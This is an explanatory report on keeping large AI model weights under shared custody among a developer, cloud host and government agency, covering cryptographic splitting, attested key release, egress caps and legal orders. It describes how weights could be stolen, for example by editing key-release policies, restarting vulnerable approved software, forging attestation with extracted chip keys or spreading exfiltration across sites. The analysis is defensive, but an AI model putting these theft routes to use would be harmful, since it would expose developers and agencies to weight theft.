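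Research in 2026 has produced faster methods but not much larger models. Ma and colleagues made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast in tests on smaller models. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024. Two systems have exceeded that size. One has 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token, and the other has 70 billion but encrypts only part of the calculation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, says most tests still use models no larger than BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters.

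Das and colleagues also estimated how long existing methods would take with larger models. At 70 billion parameters, one token would take between two minutes and four hours, depending on the method. At 405 billion, Puma's method would take about 2.6 hours per token. If the time kept growing in proportion to size, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would need about 18 hours per token, and a 500-token answer would take about a year. This extrapolation is very rough, and a model that uses only some of its weights for each token should be faster. But even if it ran a thousand times faster, each token would still take more than a minute.

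The times in the table would probably be longer between real organisations. *Beyond Latency* (2026) argues that parties are hard to keep independent if all their servers are in one building, perhaps under one provider's control, so it treats long-distance networks as the normal case. In its tests, a message and its reply took 70 milliseconds over a long-distance network and 0.02 milliseconds over a local one. A method that needed 5,000 such exchanges for each token would have to wait almost six minutes per token over the long-distance network and a tenth of a second over the local one.

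Most of these systems also assume that nobody cheats. Das and colleagues counted 55 that protect only against honest-but-curious parties and four that protect against parties who break the rules. A host ordered to steal the weights might well break the rules, for instance by sending false messages designed to make another party's replies reveal something. Cheng and colleagues' system divides both the prompt and the weights among three servers and tolerates one cheating server, but they tested it only on models such as BERT and GPT-2. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports protection against cheating at up to 18.9 times the speed of earlier systems. No such method helps if enough parties agree to pool their shares, or if one government orders them to.

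MPC is the only method here that keeps the weights divided while the model runs and gives each party a share that reveals nothing about them. It might already suit a small, valuable model that has to answer only a few questions a day. For a large model, the practical alternative is protective hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports that such hardware slows a model by less than 7%.

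### Different layers at different hosts

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each passing its results to the next, so two hosts could each run half the layers. The first would run the prompt through its layers and send the intermediate results to the second, which would finish the calculation. This needs no special cryptography and can run at close to normal speed if the connection is fast.

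With the 5.6-terabyte model, each host would hold about 2.8 terabytes of readable weights, half of what the developer paid to train. Neither could run the complete model alone, but this is closer to cutting a key in half than to a true split such as Shamir's scheme, in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Each host could also record what goes into and out of its layers and might use those records to train replacements for the missing ones. If the two hosts pooled their files, they would immediately have the whole model.

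The intermediate results can expose the customer's data too. Das and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed prompts from these results, and another that recovered weights from a system designed to hide them by shuffling.

In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues tried to make stolen layers harder to combine. They considered a large network of volunteers who train and run a model together, as described in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). A volunteer might leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every group of layers. If the model has ten groups and the volunteer has a 1% chance of getting any particular group each time, they have about a 94% chance of collecting all ten within 500 attempts.

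The defence changes the weights on both sides of each boundary in ways that cancel out. In a simplified version, one host multiplies its output by 5 and the next divides its input by 5, so the model's answers stay the same. Later the hosts multiply and divide by a further 3, making 15 in total. A thief who combines the first host's old layers with the second host's new ones gets numbers a third of the correct size. The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the hosts discard each matrix after using it.

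Long and colleagues found that a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by 3%. After 10,000 changes, models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters worked as well as before. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched layers with further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train the model from scratch. These are small models, and a repair method that needs less data may exist.

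The defence would help if a burglar stole one host's layers in January and the other's in March. It does nothing against two hosts who copy their layers at the same moment, because the changes cancel out. Long and colleagues assume that any attacker controls only a small fraction of a big network, but with two or three fixed hosts, each controls a large part of the model from the start.

A developer that trains a model alone can always keep a copy, even if it later divides the model into shares. Their approach avoids this by having several organisations train the model together from the beginning, each with its own layers, so that none of them, including the developer, ever has the whole model.

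## Releasing the key only to approved hardware

A developer that has the whole model can send encrypted weights to another organisation and control where they can be decrypted. The developer releases the key only to a machine that proves, through attestation, what hardware and software it uses. Confidential computing then stops the machine's operator from reading the decrypted weights.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how to build such a system for running a model. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a design for others to copy, meant to let developers keep exclusive control of their weights when a model runs on a customer's premises.

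### From a signed report to a readable model

Both designs use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a computer. The hardware stops even the operating system from reading the area's memory and disables the tools programmers normally use to inspect a running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that a thief may control every machine and network outside the TEE, and that each organisation involved may try to steal from the others. Guarding against theft by the organisations themselves is close to the goal of split custody at the organisation level.

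The key service recognises approved software by its measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the program. *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on attestation, describes how software in a TEE typically signs its measurements with a key the hardware protects. A remote computer can check the signature before sending a secret.

For the 5.6-terabyte model at the cloud host, a release could combine Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

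1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host. It puts the wrapping key in a key service, with a policy that lists the approved measurements and hardware.
2. The host starts the approved program inside a TEE.
3. The key service sends the program a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The TEE returns a signed report containing that number, the program's measurement and the state of the processor and accelerators. The report also includes a temporary public key, whose private half never leaves the TEE.
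5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the report with the policy.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host's network carries the message, but only the TEE can open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering requests.

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report, recorded when the machine was running different software. The temporary key protects against someone forwarding a genuine report from an approved machine to have the key released to them. They would receive only an encrypted message that the approved machine alone could open. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects unexpected firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), disabled security features and revoked certificates.

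The protection has to extend to the accelerators, which do most of the computation. Some, including NVIDIA's H100, can keep the decrypted weights in private memory. Older designs attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because data travels between the two unencrypted.

A very large model also needs protected links between many accelerators, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude from their paper. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes tests on servers with RTX PRO 6000 accelerators. Each has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the example model would need at least 59 of them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. Divided evenly among the rack's 72 accelerators, the example model's weights would take up about 78 gigabytes on each.

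Protected inference appears to be only slightly slower than normal. NVIDIA reports that it ran at up to 98% of normal speed in its tests, though that is a vendor's best result.

### Who can change the key service's policy

The policy determines which software gets the key, so anyone who can change the policy can get the weights. A dishonest administrator could add the measurement of a program that saves the weights to disk. The hardware would correctly report that it was running this program, and the key service would release the key because the policy allowed it.

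In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the policy to authorise their own account. The thief can then use the key service to decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. Where the key service is located therefore matters as much as the chips.

| Location of the key service | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
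|---|---|---|
| The host's standard service, under the developer's account | The host, or anyone controlling the developer's account | The host can reach the equipment that enforces the policy |
| A machine the developer controls | The developer's administrators | The developer must secure the connection and check reports correctly |
| Inside the TEE at the host | Someone who defeats the TEE or changes its approved software | A restart may lose the key if the TEE has no protected storage |

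The first option is the most convenient but does not prevent the host from copying the weights. The second prevents the host from changing the policy if the developer builds the service well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third, because those levels call for keys to be generated and kept inside the TEE.

NVIDIA's design puts the key service on the customer's premises, so a government agency could physically hold both the encrypted weights and the machine that releases their key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the service to a "key-release authority", which enforces the policy and should not normally administer the servers that run the model. But the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If that administrator works for the agency, the agency's management may be able to get the key by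 ordering the administrator to release it.

A developer can reduce the opportunities for misuse by keeping the key service offline until a server needs to decrypt the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest doing this for especially risky models and logging every use. The extra step would slow restarts but give human approvers time to question an unexpected request.

### Approved software and the keys for updates

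A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. An approved program with a command for exporting weights still has that command inside a TEE. A bug in the code that reads users' prompts might also let an attacker take over the program and copy the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the source code and check that the finished program came from it, since whoever builds the program could add something. In a reproducible build, the developer and the host each compile the same source and should get identical files. If the files match, neither has to trust the other's build computer. Both could still overlook a flaw in the source or use the same corrupted compiler.

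NVIDIA asks for less in ordinary deployments, where the parties can agree on signed software, network restrictions and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It says that high-assurance deployments may need a source review or reproducible builds. In NVIDIA's design, the developer supplies the operating system image and software that run inside the TEE. This suits a developer protecting its original weights from an agency, but is less suitable for an agency that has tuned the model on secret material, because NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a malicious image from the developer.

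Publishing the code that runs a model can help protect both customers' data and the model's weights. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish all the software it uses to run models in confidential computing. Auditors could then check that the software does not log or leak customers' data. Cohere's stated purpose is to protect customers, but auditors could use the same review to look for ways the software could export the weights.

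Updates create another way around the policy. If the policy accepts any program that carries the developer's signature, instead of listing exact measurements, whoever controls the signing key can, without changing the policy, approve a version that exports the weights. An exact list prevents this, but someone then has to change the list for each security fix.

If the parties find a serious flaw in the program and install a new version, a thief may restart the old one and use the flaw to steal the weights. The old version's measurement and signature are genuine, so the key service will release the key to it unless someone has removed that version from the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

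The technical documents differ on who registers approved versions. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the hash of the approved image to be registered before the service releases any production key. It names the developer and the owner of the protected platform as responsible for the image. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software register the reference values. If the agency is the platform operator, the developer should have to countersign those values.

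| Control | How one organisation could misuse it | A joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Key-release policy | Approve a program that exports weights | Both organisations sign each policy |
| Approved software | Hide an export function in the finished program | Both build it from reviewed source and compare results |
| Software signing key | Sign a harmful update | Require both signatures and list the exact measurement |
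| List of withdrawn versions | Leave a vulnerable version approved | Let either organisation withdraw a version |
| Key-service administration | Ignore the signed policy and release the key | Divide the key between separately run services |

The fourth rule needs only one organisation because withdrawing a version cannot release the weights. But it could stop the model, so the parties would need a tested replacement ready.

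### Requiring two organisations to release the key

Requiring both the developer and the host to sign every policy change helps only if the key service enforces the requirement. If the service runs on an ordinary computer controlled by the host, the host could bypass the policy without changing it, either by replacing the software that checks the signatures or by extracting the wrapping key from the computer's memory.

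A stronger arrangement splits the key between the developer's key service and the other organisation's, so that neither part alone reveals anything about it. Both services check the same TEE, but each applies its own policy and has its own administrators. They encrypt their parts with the TEE's temporary public key, and the program inside the TEE combines them.

If the host then adds a harmful program to its own policy, it can obtain only its own part, because the developer's service will reject a program whose measurement is missing from the developer's policy. The developer faces the same obstacle if it tries to release the host's copy to a machine of its own. Either organisation can also refuse to release its part, so each can veto starting the model.

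The two checks are less independent than they look. Both services rely on the chip maker's signatures, so a thief who can forge a convincing report may deceive both at once. The services could also share a bug if they run the same checking software. This resembles the Minot flight, where several groups trusted the same mistaken schedule, and the remedy is similar. Each organisation should write or choose its checking software separately and compare each request with its own record of expected restarts.

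Joint release also doesn't protect copies made before the developer divided the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a very risky model might need to be protected from its owner from the start of training. They say the developer could either train on tightly secured servers, then encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the readable files, or do all the training and encryption inside TEEs. With the first method, outsiders must trust that nobody kept a readable copy. The second requires confidential computing for the entire training process, which is harder than using it to run the finished model.

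### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for these agreements. It identifies a model's weights and sets the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, contrasted the manifest with existing products that protect customers' data, saying it "protects the model from the customer".

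Siddique describes the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and its custodian, the organisation that operates the key-release service, both sign the policy, which lists the approved software measurements and the required evidence about the hardware. Before releasing a key, the service checks that evidence against the one manifest it is configured to trust, so a customer cannot substitute a different manifest with valid signatures from other people.

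In the earlier example, the developer would be the builder and the host or agency might be the custodian. A new version of the software would have a new measurement, so it would need a policy that both had signed. But the custodian still runs the key service, and the signatures alone would not stop its administrators from tampering with the service. The organisations would need to run the service inside a TEE that both could check, or divide the key between two services.

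The format also makes permission temporary. The program must renew it at agreed intervals, and if it cannot, it must stop answering requests and erase its key. This gives the developer a continuing veto, like the one the American officer had over each Thor launch. An agency that keeps its servers off outside networks would need another way to receive renewals, such as a courier carrying a signed file. It would also need a clock that its administrators could not turn back.

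Renewal depends on the approved program doing what the format requires. Siddique warns that a change of state in the accompanying Python code does not prove that a real system has erased its memory. If someone has already copied the weights out, withholding renewal will not affect their copy.

The public evidence for the format is limited. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a developer preview with 91 tests. In Siddique's demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key when the software's measurement was on the approved list and refused when it was not. The tests check these decisions, signatures, continuing permission and the records of models derived from an original. They use synthetic evidence and do not cover the cryptographic checks on accelerators. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification.

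According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE has also run the exchange using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The company reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. These results suggest that the exchange works on current equipment and that others could verify the build, but they do not show that it would survive an attack by the organisation that owns the building.

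### What the chip maker's signature proves

The key service trusts a report because its signature traces back to the chip maker. The maker is therefore also a party to the custody arrangement, even if it never handles the weights. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys might forge reports for unprotected machines. A government might also order a maker to sign harmful firmware, which could undermine the security of every chip that accepted it.

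Using chips from two companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. A server might have an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA accelerators, and the key service might require evidence from both. Intel explains that trust in the accelerator's TEE depends on the processor's TEE, which also manages the data passing between them. A thief who defeats the processor may therefore be able to defeat the whole arrangement.

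An agency that runs the checks locally still depends on the hardware makers. Intel's local verifier gets its reference values for NVIDIA accelerators from NVIDIA's service. An agency with a sealed network could import these values, but it would need to know that they were genuine and current. With old values, the verifier might accept firmware that NVIDIA had since found to be vulnerable.

Makers cannot rule out mistakes in their own designs either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the risks as including flaws in hardware, firmware and drivers, and side channels, which let an attacker learn secrets from signs such as timing. They cite RAND's advice that, at its highest security level, developers employ experts to look for unknown flaws in these components.

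### Physical attacks

A host or agency has physical access to its servers, so it can attack them in ways a remote intruder cannot. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated several attacks that put inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory. One of these, Battering RAM, broke protections on Intel and AMD processors. Another, TEE.fail, worked on newer servers and recovered keys that Intel processors used to prove their identity. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine the checks on NVIDIA accelerators.

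The theft of an identity key is worse for custody than a failure on one machine because a thief could use the stolen key to sign a false report that an unprotected computer is safe. The key service might then send that computer the model's key. Pogorelec writes of the Weight Custody Manifest that no one can tell from a valid signature whether someone has extracted the signing key from its chip. OPAQUE points users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

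Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 findings by saying that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels. Products with these limits are reasonable for a company that rents servers from a host it trusts to guard the building, but much less helpful to a developer that wants protection from the host itself.

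The exclusion also means that a system built exactly to NVIDIA's reference architecture would need further defences to meet RAND's recommendations for its two highest security levels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND wants TEEs at those levels to include protection against physical attacks.

Some of those defences come from the older custody systems. The developer could require two-person rules in the server room, tamper-evident seals on the machines and cameras whose recordings the host cannot alter. Its policy could accept only registered chips, so that an approved model of server in an unknown laboratory would not qualify. Inspectors could compare the machines with the register and destroy failed parts rather than let the host take them. These measures make an attack harder to hide, but an organisation that controls the doors, guards and cameras can still defeat them all, so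 staff from another organisation would have to control at least some of that security.

### Weight Enclaves and a cap on outgoing data

If a TEE fails, the facility's own controls can still slow theft. The draft SL5 Standard caps how quickly data can leave a Weight Enclave, a guarded part of a data centre, so larger transfers have to use physical media. A Weight Enclave is different from a "secure enclave", which usually means a TEE inside a computer.

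A cap on outgoing data is useful because it works even when nobody can tell which data is being stolen. Suppose a Weight Enclave can send out one megabit (a million bits) per second. Even a thief using the entire connection would need about 93 days to take one terabyte (eight trillion bits). At the same rate, the 5.6-terabyte model would take about 519 days.

| Data leaving the enclave | Size | Time at one megabit per second |
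|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 5.6 terabytes | 519 days |
| One terabyte of weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| The model compressed to one-sixteenth | 350 gigabytes | 32 days |
| A small set of changes from tuning | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours |
| A billion tokens of text, at four bytes each | 4 gigabytes | 9 hours |
| A data key | 32 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |

Delay helps only if someone discovers the theft before it finishes. An undetected intruder could spend 93 days copying a terabyte, so monitoring has to detect steady small flows as well as sudden large ones. The thief could also compress the weights first, though this might reduce the stolen model's quality. The compression in the table is illustrative.

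A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the data key, and no practical cap on outbound data can stop a 32-byte key from leaving. The register of encrypted copies therefore still matters, as does hardware that never releases the key. An agency's changes to a model it has tuned may be much smaller than the original model, so a thief who already had the original might need to steal only the changes.

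The limit also has to cover every route by which the weights could leave. If ten sites each have a copy of the one-terabyte model and a one-megabit-per-second connection, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days instead of 93. Copying the weights to a removable drive could be faster still, and the bandwidth cap would not slow it.

Legitimate users need the same outgoing connection, so a low cap limits how many people a service can serve at once. One megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, assuming four bytes per token and no other traffic. At 50 tokens per second for each answer, that would serve about 620 people at once. This could be enough for one government agency, but a public service might need a thousand times the capacity, or one gigabit per second. At that rate, the connection could send out a terabyte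 in a little over two hours.

Whoever controls the limiting device can also remove the limit. If the host owns the device and can change its settings remotely, the limit protects against an intruder in the servers but not against the host's management. A connection with a fixed physical limit, behind a lock that the developer also controls, would be better for split custody. If the connection is in an agency's own building, the developer would need its own staff or a trusted third party to inspect it.

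### A secure weight module

A secure weight module is a proposed device that would protect a model's weights the way a hardware security module protects a key. Authorised users could run the model, but nobody could extract the weights. The device would be purpose-built rather than a protection added to a general server.

The size of language models makes the analogy difficult. A hardware security module can sign a document internally because the key and the calculation are small, but a language model has to move large numbers of weights to its processors for each token. If the example model used every weight each time, producing 20 tokens per second would require moving 112 terabytes of data per second. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which would reduce this figure, but it would still be enormous.

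If the module only stores and decrypts the weights, the accelerators outside it receive a readable copy. The designers would then have to protect those accelerators too, and would face the difficulties of confidential computing again. If the accelerators are inside the module, its tamper protection has to surround a large, hot machine with many parts that can fail.

Repairs would then be a custody problem, because an engineer who can replace an accelerator may also be able to attach recording equipment. Discarding the whole module after one fault would avoid this but would be expensive. The module would also need software updates, and one organisation alone must not be able to approve an update that exports the weights. A module that erased the weights when opened would resemble the self-destructing nuclear weapon Wiesner wanted, but the owners would need another protected copy in case of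 a false alarm.

### Imitation from the model's answers

Even a perfect module would have to send out the model's answers, and a customer could use those answers to train an imitation without reading the weights. Microsoft (2026) describes this technique, distillation, as using one model's outputs to help train another, and urges policymakers not to confuse its legitimate uses with misappropriation.

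The cap on outgoing data offers little protection here. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would make a billion tokens of training material. At four bytes per token, they would take about nine hours to send over a one-megabit-per-second connection, if the model could produce them that quickly. The example model's weights would take 519 days to send over the same connection.

Unlike copying the weights, imitating the model requires the customer to pay for its answers and train another model on them. The imitation may perform worse, especially on tasks that the questions did not cover, and it does not reveal the original weights. The developer may also notice the unusual volume or pattern of requests and stop answering. But a modest imitation may be enough for a customer that wants only one narrow ability.

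Confidential computing can make it harder to detect a customer using the model's answers to train an imitation. NVIDIA's design prevents the developer from seeing the customer's inputs and outputs. That is one of its main attractions for an agency with secret data, but it also prevents the developer from checking requests for signs of imitation. The approved program could limit the total number of tokens without revealing their content. But if the agency's ordinary work needs a billion tokens a month, a limit high enough for that work would also allow enough answers to train an imitation.

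## A worked arrangement between developer, cloud host and government

The three organisations in the earlier example could combine these methods so that the agency can use the 5.6-terabyte model in the host's data centre, but neither the agency nor the host can copy it alone. The arrangement below is hypothetical.

### Who holds what

The host stores the encrypted weights and owns the servers. The developer and the agency each hold one part of the data key. Each runs its own key service, which sends its part only to hardware that passes attestation. Each names three officers, two of whom must sign any approval. If every officer is available 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, both organisations will have enough officers to sign 98.6% of the time.

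An escrow agent holds a duplicate of the developer's part and makes the same hardware checks before releasing it. If the agency's use of the model is still lawful, the agent may act in two emergencies: when the developer's key service has been down for 24 hours, and when the developer has withdrawn without the agreed notice. Because the duplicate cannot replace the agency's part, the developer and the escrow agent cannot bypass the agency. They could do so if the three held shares in a 2-of-3 scheme.

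OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* suggests a looser rule for a model inside a secure enclave, under which any two of the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee can permit a use. The regulator and the committee could then outvote the company. Requiring both the developer and the agency to approve a use protects each of them better but makes deadlock more likely, so the arrangement needs an escrow agent.

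The servers are in a cage with two locks. The host's staff can open one, and only the developer's staff can open the other. A record office separate from all the other organisations keeps the register.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its original weights and one key part | The agency's key part |
| Cloud host | The encrypted weights and the servers | Both key parts |
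| Agency | One key part | The developer's key part and the encrypted weights |
| Escrow agent | A duplicate of the developer's key part | The agency's key part and the encrypted weights |
| Record office | The register | The weights and both key parts |

### From delivery to destruction

Two developer employees encrypt a copy of the weights with a new data key, write it to a storage unit and seal the unit. They split the key, send the agency its part, deposit the duplicate with the escrow agent and erase the whole key. The developer can safely create the whole key on its own machine because it already has the weights. A courier takes the unit to the host, where two custodians check the seal and the file's hash. The developer reports the shipment to the record office, and the host confirms receipt within a day. The register now lists the model's version, the file's hash, the unit's serial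 number and location, the responsible custodian and an end date.

To load the model, the host starts the approved program on servers whose chips are in the register. The officers at the developer and the agency receive a request listing the model's version, the program's measurement and the chips' serial numbers, and they compare it with their own schedules. Once two officers at each organisation have signed, the two key services check the hardware and release their parts of the key. The approval lasts 30 days. The record office logs the four names, the measurement, the chips and the expiry date. The first load also proves that both key parts are genuine, and a yearly drill does the same for the escrow agent's duplicate.

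If a power failure stops the servers overnight, finding four officers could take hours, so the 30-day approval also covers restarts of the same program on the same chips. The key services repeat their checks and release their parts automatically, and each restart adds an entry to the register. After three restarts in a day, any further restart needs the officers' approval, because someone may be using the restarts to test an attack on the hardware. A replacement server always needs a new approval.

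A new version of the model goes through the whole delivery process again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, explains that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before approving it for operations. In the worked arrangement, the old model keeps running during these tests, so the agency can reject a new one without losing service. The host needs enough spare accelerators to hold both models.

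Either the developer or the agency can withdraw with 180 days' notice. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave its own staff the same time to remove Anthropic's products, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying models and engineers during the transition. Because a contract should not depend on such an offer, the escrow agent approves loads for the rest of the notice period if the developer stops doing so early. A developer with evidence of theft may suspend the service at once, and an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance then has 72 hours to decide whether the escrow agent may act.

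On the end date the approval lapses, and the program erases the key from the servers' memory. The agency erases its key part and any back-ups while a developer employee watches. The developer and the escrow agent erase theirs in front of an agency employee. Erasing every copy of either part is enough to prevent the key from being rebuilt, so neither the agency nor the developer has to trust the other's erasure. The host wipes the storage unit, and its two custodians sign a destruction report that closes the entry in the register.

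### Testing the arrangement

The table assumes that officers read what they sign. "Defeating the hardware" means extracting the weights or the key from a protected server, for example by physically attacking it.

| Event | Can they copy the weights? | Can they run the model? | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupt developer employee | Not the host's copy; the original depends on the developer's own rules | No, under the same rules | Briefly, by sabotaging the key service |
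| One corrupt host employee | Only by defeating the hardware | No | Yes, by cutting the power |
| One corrupt agency employee | No | Only as an ordinary user | Briefly, by sabotaging the key service |
| One corrupt employee at the escrow agent or record office | No | No | Only if the developer is already missing |
| Developer as a whole | Yes, from its original | Yes, on its own machines | Until the escrow agent acts; new versions indefinitely |
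| Host as a whole | Only by defeating the hardware | No | Yes |
| Agency as a whole | No | Yes, while an approval lasts | Yes |
| Developer and host | Yes, from the original | Yes | Yes |
| Developer and agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host and agency | Only by defeating the hardware | Yes, while an approval lasts | Yes |
| Host, agency and escrow agent | Yes, if the agent skips its hardware checks | Yes | Yes |
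| Order to the developer | Yes, from the original | Yes | Yes, unless the escrow agent may lawfully act |
| Order to the host | Only by defeating the hardware | No | Yes |
| Order to the agency | No | Yes, while an approval lasts | Yes |
| Compromised chip maker | Yes, with an accomplice at the host | Yes, with the stolen copy | Yes, by revoking the chips' certificates |
| Developer refuses or disappears | The original may pass to a buyer or creditor | Yes, through the escrow agent | New versions only |
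| Host refuses or disappears | No | Not until another host has a copy | Yes |
| Agency refuses or disappears | No | Not from the host's copy | Yes |

The arrangement protects best against single employees. A corrupt engineer at the host would have to attack a server inside a cage they cannot open alone. The host's management has a better chance of succeeding, since it owns the building and has months to prepare. If the agency helps management, the developer's veto over copying depends almost entirely on the hardware, because the developer's key part enters the servers at every load.

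However the key is divided, the host can still block the model. In its threat model, NVIDIA relies on the operator to keep the service available, since the operator can turn off the machines, cut the network or refuse to start the program. The agency could pay a second host to keep another encrypted copy ready, but thieves would then have a second building to target.

The escrow agent also weakens the developer's position. The agency and the host would otherwise need the developer's part to assemble the key, but with an agent involved they could persuade or pressure the agent instead. The developer therefore has good reason to want an agent that does no other business with the agency.

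### Orders to one party

A court or government can order one party to do something the others have not agreed to. Such an order would obtain encrypted files from the host and one key part from the agency, but it could obtain the readable weights from the developer.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude and drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. He warned that if the company refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude it.

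The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the President two powers, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The first, which is well established, puts government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The second allows the President to make companies accept contracts and to allocate their services on conditions he sets. The government has rarely used this second power since the 1950s, and it is unclear whether the power covers products that a company does not already make.

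Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a somewhat stronger case if it demanded the same model without the contract terms. An order to retrain the model looks more like a demand for a new product and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. He compares such an order to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge rejected one of those attempts, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

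A demand for the weights would fall between these two cases. The file already exists, but the regulations by default let companies refuse orders for "an item not supplied", and a developer that sells only access could say it has never offered the file to anyone.

Disobeying a formal order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take days. That works for an order about contract terms, because the court can restore them. But a developer ordered to hand over weights would need the court's decision first, because a copy handed over on the first day would still exist after the developer had won its case.

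An order to stop using a model is easier to enforce because it needs to reach only one party that the others cannot replace. A June 2026 order led Anthropic to disable two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A government that can block a model can therefore use that power to negotiate changes.

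If the developer, the host and the escrow agent are all American companies and the customer is an American agency, one government can put pressure on all four. If one key holder were in another country, that government would need foreign cooperation, as with the separate British and American chains of command for Thor.

### The developer's original copy

The table's copying column is "yes" whenever the developer as a whole takes part, because the developer made the weights and normally keeps a full copy. The arrangement therefore restrains only the other organisations. This suits a developer that wants protection from its customers, but it doesn't help an agency or a public that worries about the developer's management selling the weights or moving them abroad.

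The agency's tuned version is different because the developer would have no copy of it. Suppose the tuning takes place on the host's protected servers, using a program that both organisations have approved. The hardware creates a new key and splits it between them before any of the tuned weights leave protected memory. The developer could then get a copy only with the agency's help or by defeating the hardware. The agency would need to back up its own key part at a second site, because if that part were lost, the tuned version would become unreadable and the developer could not send a replacement.

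The same method could in principle cover a model from the first day of training. Thiergart and colleagues want training done inside Weight Enclaves, but under the developer's sole control. Shared custody would add a second organisation that approves the training program and holds part of the key to every checkpoint. A 90-day run that saved a checkpoint every hour would produce 2,160 checkpoints, too many for the officers to approve individually. They would have to approve the program and the chips, then let the key services work automatically.

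The second organisation would need engineers who could judge changes to the training code, and researchers would have to wait for their decisions. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators cannot stop someone from leaking data by combining individually permitted operations. They also say their limits on outgoing data may rule out training across several sites. They raise the idea of exchanging updates once a day on physical media, but call it speculative.

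Few developers would accept these terms for their main product, because the other organisation could block every use of it. A model built for one government is a more plausible place to start. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. An agency that pays for such a model could require joint custody in the contract before training begins.

The alternative would be verified destruction, in which the developer would train the model alone, deliver the encrypted copy and then erase every other copy in front of witnesses. The witnesses could confirm the erasure of every copy in the register, but they could not rule out an unregistered one, because the file would fit on one large hard drive. The developer would also have to give up serving the model to other customers, or serve it only from copies under joint custody.

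### How outsiders could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways for countries to check each other's AI work in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and many of these could also apply to companies. They prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips. Tracking chips also helps with a hidden copy of the weights, because a drive is easy to hide but running the example model takes at least 59 accelerators with 96 gigabytes of memory each.

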